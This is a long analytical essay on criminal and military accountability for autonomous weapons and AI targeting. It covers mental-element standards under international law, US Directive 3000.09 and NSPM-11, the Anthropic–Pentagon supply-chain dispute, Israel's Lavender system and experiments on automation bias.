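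Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. A person who doesn't want a result must at least be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC has read as virtual certainty. Scholars debate whether the word "intentionally" in the statute's article on war crimes sets a lower standard, but many conclude that recklessness is not enough.

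Prosecutors have less to prove under Additional Protocol I than at the ICC. Article 85 covers attacks on civilians that are made "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed. So an officer who saw a serious risk that a weapon would attack civilians and launched it anyway might be guilty under the protocol but not at the ICC. Bo and colleagues add that some national laws also punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

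Ohlin expects recklessness to be the usual problem, since few commanders will set out to massacre civilians with an autonomous weapon. He is uneasy about convicting a reckless officer of the same crime as someone who murders prisoners. National laws usually include manslaughter or a similar offence, but international law has no equivalent, so Ohlin would add a lesser offence. He thinks a shorter sentence would not be enough, because the conviction itself should reflect how guilty someone is. His objection is about fairness to the accused, but the issue also matters to victims, because judges may be reluctant to convict when the only available offence seems too severe.

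Treating the user as the attacker works less well when he launched the weapon lawfully and then failed to stop it. For example, an operator might see on his screen that a munition is heading for a bus and not press the abort button. Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether his inaction counts as committing the attack, because the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Failing to take precautions is also not a war crime in itself. Command responsibility punishes failures to act, which is largely why it appeals to Buchan and Tsagourias.

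### What a 2 per cent error rate would prove

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade has a loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles, and that in tests 2 per cent of its attacks hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. The brigade commander approves 200 attacks over a month. If the battlefield resembles the tests and errors are independent, he should expect four wrong strikes. The chance of none is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8 per cent, so he can be about 98 per cent sure that the attacks will hit at least one civilian vehicle.

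A lieutenant who launches one of these munitions takes a 2 per cent risk of killing civilians, far short of virtual certainty, but over 200 attacks his brigade commander comes close to it. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events and so satisfied article 30. The defence would reply that all 200 attacks were aimed at tanks, and that any general who fires thousands of shells knows a few will land on the wrong house. The defence would probably win, since otherwise a campaign could become criminal merely because it was long, even though no single attack was riskier than the rest.

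The size of the campaign should still affect what the commander does. A commander who expects four wrong strikes has good reason to ask for a second sensor check before each attack. If he could easily have had one and refused it, his recklessness is much easier to prove.

He also needs to know what the 2 per cent refers to. In the example it is the share of attacks that go wrong. Test reports might instead give the share of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for armour, which sounds similar but can be far worse. If the valley contains 1,000 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks, and the software examines them all, it will mistake about 20 civilian vehicles for tanks. Even if it finds every real tank, about half of its targets will be civilian. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* warns against judging a weapon by laboratory results alone, because its reliability also depends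 on who uses it and where.

The table shows how the law would probably treat different commanders, assuming that the munition kills civilians in each case.

| What the commander knew at launch | Mental state | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime under Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had set the weapon to attack civilian vehicles because he wanted to hit them | Intent | Yes | Yes |
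| It mistook every tractor for a tank, and only tractors would be on the road | Knowledge | Very probably | Yes |
| Tests gave 2 per cent of attacks, but the harvest had since filled the road with machines that the software often confused with tanks | Recklessness | Probably not | Yes, on the ICRC's reading |
| Tests gave 2 per cent of attacks, conditions matched them, and he had checked the area | Awareness of a risk that may have been justified | No | Probably not |
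| Nothing about errors, because he had not opened the test report | Negligence | No | No |
| Nothing about a new fault that nobody had reason to suspect | None | No | No |

The commander who left the report unopened is in a better legal position than the one who read it and worried about the harvest. This result is perverse, though the first commander's own army could punish him for dereliction. If he avoided the report because he guessed what was in it, a court might well infer that he had seen the risk.

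The error rate the army measures in testing is less useful if the software keeps learning afterwards, because the test report then describes an earlier version. Bo and colleagues report that some states have ruled out weapons that keep learning in the field. Even without such learning, an update can suddenly change the error rate.

Some lawyers think a commander should understand how the weapon works internally, while experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted thought it enough to know what effects it would have in a particular attack. The narrower requirement seems right, because an officer can use a radar properly without being able to build one. Bo and colleagues also think a commander may assume that testers and developers did their work in good faith. States must review new weapons for legality, and can use these reviews to help write manuals on where a weapon is safe to use. If a commander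 ignores the manual, prosecutors can use that as evidence of what he knew.

Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon where he can't reliably predict what it will do, though they don't expect him to foresee every way it could react to its surroundings. In many cases that shifts attention from the unexpected strike to the decision to launch, which is much easier for a court to judge.

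### What the human crew knew after the first failure

Command responsibility can apply if the person who launches the weapon counts as the perpetrator, because the commander then has a human subordinate who committed the crime. If a lieutenant uses an autonomous weapon to kill villagers on purpose, a captain who knows of it and does nothing is liable in the ordinary way.

Spadaro says that before an autonomous weapon is used, a superior should make sure operators know how it can fail and how to switch it off. Spadaro adds that the commander must understand the weapon well enough to judge whether a particular use is lawful, and should limit the area and time in which it operates. The commander also needs reports on each attack, because a failure changes what everyone knows about the weapon.

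Suppose the munition destroys the villagers' bulldozer on Monday, and nobody had reason to expect this. The lieutenant who launched the munition lacked the mental element, so he has committed no crime, and his captain can't be liable for failing to prevent one. On Tuesday they both watch the video. On Thursday the lieutenant sends the same weapon, with the same software, into the same valley, where it destroys a second bulldozer, but by then both men are on notice. Spadaro thinks a superior in this position may have to keep the weapon out of use until it is fixed.

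The "should have known" standard in article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only to the commander. To convict a captain under it, prosecutors must still show that his lieutenant committed a war crime. If the lieutenant was merely reckless, the ICC would probably find that he had not committed one, and the captain would be acquitted too, however careless he had been. People who recommend command responsibility because it is easier to prove tend to overlook this requirement.

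It is also unclear how similar the failures must be. A defence lawyer could cite the ruling on Kubura's two episodes of plunder and argue that when a weapon mistook a bulldozer for a tank, its commander had no warning that it would mistake a bus for one, especially if the weapon was updated in between. But the ICTY also accepted general warnings about soldiers, so a report that the weapon confuses heavy civilian vehicles with tanks should be enough warning of both mistakes.

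### How much of the gap is new

Sceptics think the problem is exaggerated. Marcus Schulzke, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that soldiers are less autonomous than Sparrow's argument suggests, because superiors decide where they go, what they carry and when they may fire. Armies already divide responsibility between soldiers and the people who set those limits, and Schulzke would similarly divide it among commanders and developers when a machine fires. This works well for moral blame and discipline, but a criminal court has to find a particular person guilty and can't convict anyone of a fraction of a war crime.

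Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and never panics. He argues that the accountability gap should worry people only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers, whose honest mistakes also go unpunished.

In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo accepts that the gap already exists but sees no reason to tolerate it. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison yet, since there are no good statistics on how often soldiers pick the wrong target. She also thinks that "mistake" is often a convenient word for systemic failures. The person who prepares a target can blame the commander's pressure, the commander can blame the intelligence, and each can feel innocent. AI adds more people to that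 chain. Bo fears the opposite error too, in which one person takes too much of the blame. After some accidents with automated aircraft, investigators blamed the pilot although the automation had taken over much of the flying. When Bo wrote in May 2025, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting. Heller answered his critics the same year in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

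Heller is right about many cases. No accountability is lost when a weapon makes an error that a careful soldier would also have made, when a commander uses it to murder people, or when he knows that it can't do what he is asking of it. A fair assessment should also count the crimes that autonomous weapons would prevent, not only those they make harder to punish. The killers at My Lai acted deliberately, and a weapon that attacks only armoured vehicles would not have targeted the villagers.

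But some gap in responsibility remains. A gunner may see through his sight that villagers are standing around the bulldozer, and if he fires anyway, he may be guilty of murder. When the software decides, there may be nobody who saw them. The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, quoted by Rethinking SLIC, expect highly autonomous weapons to take over roles in which soldiers would have been responsible for such acts. A killing that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it can then become an accident. Spadaro would therefore concentrate on keeping a person in enough control of each weapon to be directly responsible for what it does.

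The ICC probably can't punish reckless launches, though states could change that by amending the law. Cases where the relevant knowledge is scattered among several people will be harder to deal with. A test engineer may know that the software confuses tractors with tanks, while an intelligence officer knows that the harvest has begun. If neither tells the commander, he may launch the weapon in good faith. The army as a whole would have had the information it needed to spare the people on the road, but a criminal court can't combine what three people knew to prove that one of them had a guilty mind.

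## The American rule that the commander always answers, 2012–2026

When knowledge is scattered among several people, armed forces can hold a commander accountable in a way that criminal courts can't. Even if nobody told the commander about the tractors and the harvest, a general can relieve him, because putting such information together is part of his job. American policy on autonomous weapons relies on this kind of accountability. The Pentagon has detailed rules on how its staff design, test and approve the weapons, and it expects commanders to answer for using them.

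### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, and Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 version when she held the same post. Both require autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

Neither version defines that phrase. Some flexibility is sensible, because a crew under missile attack has only seconds and must let its guns fire by themselves, while an officer who sends a munition over a valley for two hours can study the valley first. But violations of such a loose requirement are hard to prove. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", the usual term for a person who approves each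 attack.

If an Army office wants a loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks on its own, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development. They check that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

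Before troops receive the munition, senior officials must approve it again. By then, testers must have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram it if it works in unintended ways. The Army must also watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

A software update needs fresh testing, but it needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A working group can advise on this when a service asks, so in practice the service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether its own update needs a new review.

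| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who approves fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
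| Defensive weapons that skip senior review | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and vehicles, unless they select people as targets | Supervised weapons that attack only equipment; they may also protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Waiver for urgent military need | The three approvers may ask the deputy secretary, who can't waive the legal review | Any one of four officials may ask; the waiver clause no longer mentions the legal review, though another clause still requires it |

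An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". That is fair for most of it, and the new limit on area is better for civilians. But the change to the waiver is more than a clarification, because one official can now start the process, whereas the Department of Defense's 2012 text named three.

The legal review is narrow. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited class. A munition that reliably finds tanks in open desert could pass on all three counts and still be a terrible choice for a farming valley at harvest time, so the commander has to judge whether it suits the place and time.

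The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. If an officer sent the munition into terrain it had not been tested for, his superiors would have good grounds to charge him with dereliction. But an officer who took every proper step would have complied with the directive even if the munition destroyed the villagers' bulldozer.

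The directive sets no penalties and leaves the investigation of wrongful strikes to other military rules. It requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but gives people outside the department no right to see the results. Human Rights Watch reported that in January 2023 an official would not confirm whether any weapon had gone through the review introduced in 2012. Congress has since required regular reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, which helps lawmakers more than victims.

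### Kraska's case that no gap exists

James Kraska, who teaches law at the US Naval War College, argued in 2021 that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability. In his view, a commander's job makes him accountable for all the means and methods his force uses to fight, including its structure, weapons and tactics. An AI weapon is one of those means, so the commander is accountable for it too.

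The commander is directly accountable for his own decisions to select, oversee and use the weapon. Nobody has to show that a subordinate committed a crime, a requirement that makes command responsibility difficult to apply. Kraska also counts obedience to the law of armed conflict as part of military duty. When a commander breaches that law, military and civilian superiors can impose political, institutional or legal sanctions, including prosecution under the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

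Opinio Juris' *De-Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that accountability for AI should work as it does for any other weapon, and that unrealistic standards could deter armies from using AI where it would do more good than harm. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) responds to the worry that AI systems are opaque by pointing out that human decisions under stress are opaque too. A machine can record what information it processed and which options it rejected. Superiors can use that record as evidence against a commander, but outsiders can use it only if the armed forces release it. Such a record would have been very useful after the Patriot shootdowns, which left two conflicting accounts of who ordered a launch.

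The principle is older than AI. Admiral Holloway told commanding officers, in a letter reprinted by War on the Rocks, that a captain's absolute responsibility was as valid in an age of "advanced weapons systems" as it had been two centuries earlier. But the regulation he cited makes responsibility absolute except when, and to the extent that, a competent authority has relieved the officer of it. A captain whose headquarters had fixed a weapon's target profile and forbidden him to change it could argue that this exception covered him, at least in part.

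### Who can call the commander to answer

Kraska is right that a commander always has a superior who can demand an explanation. But that superior may decide to do nothing, as American superiors did after four of the five mistaken attacks between 1988 and 2021. Kraska could reply that the rule still exists when superiors choose to be lenient. That reply does little for a bereaved family, though it does answer the charge that no one can hold commanders to account.

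Military discipline does not settle an injured person's claim, just as a bus company does not settle an injured pedestrian's claim by disciplining the driver. The injured person may want an explanation of what happened, an independent judgment and compensation. Through military accountability, a general can learn what happened while the injured person receives none of these.

Militaries often say that responsibility always rests with whoever has command authority, and that they punish violations swiftly. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* accepts that this is often true, but compares armed forces to computer systems, none of which is perfectly secure. The comparison suggests that looking for places where accountability could fail is more useful to an outsider than asking whether a rule exists. With an autonomous weapon, these weak points include an update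 that nobody submitted for review, a log that only the unit holds, and an investigator who answers to the officer who approved the strike.

American voters can hold the military accountable by removing the civilian leaders who control it. A scandal can therefore force a defense secretary out of his job. Villagers in the country where a strike took place don't have this power because they can't vote in American elections.

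### Fairness to a commander who could not foresee the strike

Chris Jenks, the law professor who wrote with Roff on command responsibility, raises a different objection in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, asking whether the rule is fair to the commander.

Jenks imagines a commander who sends out two weapon systems, one with a human crew and one controlled by AI. Each mistakes a school for an enemy command post and destroys it. Jenks asks people who might forgive the crew's mistake as reasonable, but condemn the same mistake by the machine, to explain why. If the commander knows about these mistakes and sends both systems out again, and they hit more wrong buildings, he can be criminally liable for the strikes by either system because he could have foreseen them.

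The first failure is harder. Jenks describes a weapon that adds new targets to its library while it flies. An enemy could corrupt what it learns, or alter the appearance of objects so that it misidentifies them. An army may even want a weapon that behaves somewhat unpredictably, since a predictable force is easier to fight. Engineers will also have built a tolerance for risk into the weapon before the commander receives it, and he may not share that tolerance.

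The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the Pentagon's principles for AI, assumed that a commander's decision to use such a system would be voluntary, intentional and informed. Jenks doubts that every commander can be well enough informed. He also notes that an Army experiment in 2020 used AI to cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which leaves little time to think about the system's weaknesses.

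The version of the principle that Jenks quotes makes people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the 2023 directive leaves out "outcomes". The written policy therefore holds people responsible for how they handle the system, which is easier to defend than holding them responsible for every result.

How unfair Kraska's rule would be depends on the penalty. Superiors can reasonably relieve a commander they no longer trust, even if he was only unlucky, because nobody has a right to command. But a court should convict and imprison him only if he was at fault. Removal from command is the fairest penalty for an unlucky officer, though a bereaved family may find it inadequate.

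Jenks instead takes up Geoffrey Corn's idea of acquisition accountability, under which testers would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might mistake a school for a command post, and failed to limit it when they could have. This would put pressure on the people best able to make the weapon safer. It could also apply to the officials who approve weapons under Directive 3000.09, who are outside the operational chain of command. The directive lists what they must verify but not what happens to them if they verify it carelessly. Jenks accepts that if nobody could have foreseen the weapon's behaviour, nobody would be criminally liable for the first strike, just as nobody is for a soldier's reasonable mistake.

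### What Memorandum 11 covers and omits

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, replacing one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Trump blamed "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the use of AI and ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". But he also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and required systems to be reliable and controllable.

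Trump described an unbroken chain of command running from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. The White House text defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. A machine can't be a link in such a chain, which fits Kraska's view. The chain also gives Americans a sound reason to trust their forces, because they elect the person at the top, but it gives much less reassurance to foreigners who live where those forces fight.

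The memorandum's accountability clause deals mostly with Americans' rights. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for civil liberties and privacy. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". The clause does not mention the law of armed conflict or civilians killed abroad, and it includes no duty to investigate a strike, publish findings or compensate a family.

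Commanders must still follow the law of war despite those omissions. Another clause requires AI to operate in accordance with applicable laws, the opening refers to precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, and existing military law still applies. But the memorandum adds little to that law. It defines "AI incident response", including the analysis of technical malfunctions, but never uses the term in its public text. A classified annex may use it. By contrast, an agency head who grants an exception to the memorandum's rules on contractors must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

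In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objected even to the memo's language on civil liberties, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that Trump placed accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. This is the plainest form of the American rule, and it has the same weakness as Kraska's argument.

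The update to Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered had to promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to follow the memorandum's other policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. Press reports late that month said the Pentagon had not published an update, and none appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

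The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in choosing targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

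### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

If accountability comes from the chain of command, a company that restricts how soldiers use its product may seem to be interfering. This became a practical dispute when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to provide them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Federal contractors had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Pentagon in 2025, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

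After negotiations failed, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued, and *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Berg, 2026) reports its claim that the government was retaliating for the company's refusal.

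NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy. The accusation rests on a serious principle, since voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and no superior can relieve them after a failed operation. If a company could switch off a model during a battle, a commander would answer for the result without controlling the means. A supplier and the Pentagon might also disagree about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and soldiers could not wait for lawyers to settle the question.

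Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that a buyer who dislikes a product can decline to buy it, and argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to try less intrusive measures first. The company also warned that the case affected every federal contractor whose views the government disliked. The logic of accountability gives Anthropic's position some support too, because the people who build a model may know more about its errors than any commander does, and an officer who must answer for a weapon has an interest in hearing that its makers think it unsuitable.

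The two principles conflict less than they seem to in this dispute. If a company refuses to sell a model for autonomous weapons, the commander fights with what he has. If it sells the model with agreed restrictions, civilian officials have accepted those restrictions on the military's behalf and can look for another supplier. The chain of command loses a decision only if the company can interfere once the military depends on the system. But a company's restrictions are a poor substitute for public rules, because executives can drop them to win a contract and do not answer to the people the weapon endangers.

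NSPM-11 addresses that interference by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own even if it had safety concerns. The rule protects a unit in combat, but it also means that a supplier who finds a dangerous flaw needs permission to make a substantial repair. An official who is warned of such a flaw and refuses permission should answer for what follows, but the memorandum does not provide for that.

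Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. That gives suppliers a reason not to ask for restrictions. But a Fudan University analysis cites an April press report that Google obtained wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human supervision when it agreed to supply AI for "any lawful government purpose". The analysis adds that when the military uses several suppliers at once, each has less power to enforce its own policy.

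The litigation has followed two tracks because the government relied on two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. In California, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the designation made under the first law, and the government appealed. Her order, quoted by WFMD, left officials free to take any lawful action open to them before the dispute. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the second law. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during an armed conflict. They again sounded sceptical of Anthropic's case when they heard argument in May.

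In late August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the official record justifying the measures "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Her ruling does not bind the appeals court in Washington, so it does not settle the designation under the second law.

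Lin's ruling was a significant victory for Anthropic, but it concerned how the government may treat a supplier it disagrees with. It did not give suppliers a right to decide how the military uses AI, and it left the Pentagon free to buy from companies that ask for fewer limits.

### Who would answer in the Autonomous Warfare Command

The command that Hegseth announced on 30 September could change who answers for autonomous weapons, because he plans to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also plans to give the command "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth had already begun to centralise procurement. In July, he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

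A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, and both report directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes their instructions of 30 November, under which the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command should begin initial operations by 1 October. The plan needs legislation, but the two men wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create a component command.

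The plans made public so far do not specify who would answer for a strike. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to quickly build and sustain cheap unmanned systems, and to "deliver persistent combat power". The quoted phrase could mean that the command would supply drones and trained crews to the regional commanders who run American wars, or that it would conduct attacks itself.

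Special Operations Command offers a precedent, since it equips and trains its own forces. Under Directive 3000.09 its commander must test autonomous weapons, certify operators' training, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons for senior approval, as the civilian heads of the services must. If the commander of the new organisation took on those duties and also ordered strikes, one officer would answer for both the weapon and its use. That would meet part of Jenks's objection, because this commander could learn how the weapon behaved before using it and could refuse it. But the officer responsible for testing it properly would also be under pressure to field it quickly. The three senior approvals would still be an outside check if the updated directive keeps them.

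If the command only supplies the weapons, a regional commander would answer for the decision to launch one, and the supplying commander would answer for its faults. After a wrongful strike, the regional commander could blame the software, and the supplying commander could blame the choice of where the weapon was used. The defense secretary would be the lowest official with authority over both.

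## How military competition can weaken accountability, 2013–2026

An officer who must both test a weapon and field it quickly will find it hard to test it properly if a rival country seems to be ahead. Critics argue that similar pressure weakens accountability across whole armed forces. Supporting this claim requires evidence that rivalry changed how a force behaves and that the change made it harder to hold someone to account. Competition might weaken accountability by leaving officers less time to judge each target, shortening weapons tests, or giving governments a reason to remove the lawyers and investigators who slow them down.

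### Israel's Lavender system

The best-known evidence about how long officers spend reviewing targets comes from Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune (2024), the software gave people scores from 1 to 100, listed up to 37,000 of them and was thought to be about 90% accurate. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources said that officers often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

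At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the software was wrong about one person in ten, some 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and checking each target's sex would identify only the women among them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

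Later reporting carried by the NZ Herald contradicts part of that denial by describing Lavender as a machine-learning tool that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. According to the same reporting, an analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to a bank of targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

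The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF described what its directives require, while Abraham's sources described what officers did. An army can require analysts to check every target and still put them under so much pressure that they hardly do.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, accountability is in one respect simpler, because a senior officer chose how much error to accept and his superiors can ask him to justify it. But lower-ranking commanders may not have known what they were approving. According to Ynetnews, a former senior official said intelligence reports often did not make clear whether information came from people or AI. A commander who does not know that software produced a recommendation has no reason to ask about the software's error rate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, some of them involving AI, relied on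 faulty data and inexact approximations.

Lavender is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry between states. Israel was fighting Hamas, which had no comparable system, and the army wanted more targets than its analysts could find. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that the software could generate more targets in a day than people could in a year. This shows that demand for speed can displace human judgment, but the demand came from a war already under way.

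States preparing to fight each other want to attack targets faster. According to Kahn and colleagues, the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with decision-support systems that shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. An American corps using one such system, Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and recommend actions. These examples show that several armies want speed, but Kahn and colleagues do not compare how carefully each army's officers check the software's recommendations.

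### Experiments on trusting the machine

A quick decision is less dangerous if the officer is willing to reject a machine's bad advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the opposite tendency, to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone campaigns, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, which was random, though participants did not know this. They then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58% of the time in the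 laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% before hearing the robot's answer to 54% after it disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online.

Those figures probably overstate the danger in a trained force. Participants had to rely on their memory of a glimpse and could not check it. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to a better judge when unsure, but they were wrong to assume without evidence that the robot was one.

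In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including urban residents of China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. People who know a little about AI therefore seem to rely on it most, which is a concern if an army fields a system quickly and gives its users only a short course.

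In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

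This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took part three years later than the public and knew more about AI. They were also not under fire, and the experiment could not show whether people miss a danger that the software fails to flag.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing. An army should want this sensible behaviour, but it also makes good officers easier to mislead if their superiors shorten the tests and still tell them that a system has passed.

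Evidence about time pressure comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on how pathologists use AI, reports that they relied on the software more when rushed, and that their performance fell by more than the rush alone would explain. But automation bias in its purest form occurred only about 7% of the time. The doctors often kept their first opinion when the software disagreed, whether or not it was right.

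How long an officer has may therefore matter less than what the officer can see in that time. The cadets had at most ten seconds, but in the easier trials they could see the wings and tail clearly enough to tell that bad advice was wrong. An officer who has 20 seconds but sees only a name and a score is in a situation closer to that of the people in Holbrook's laboratory.

### Blaming the nearest person

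If such an officer approves a wrongful strike, he is the obvious person to blame. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why that can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation.

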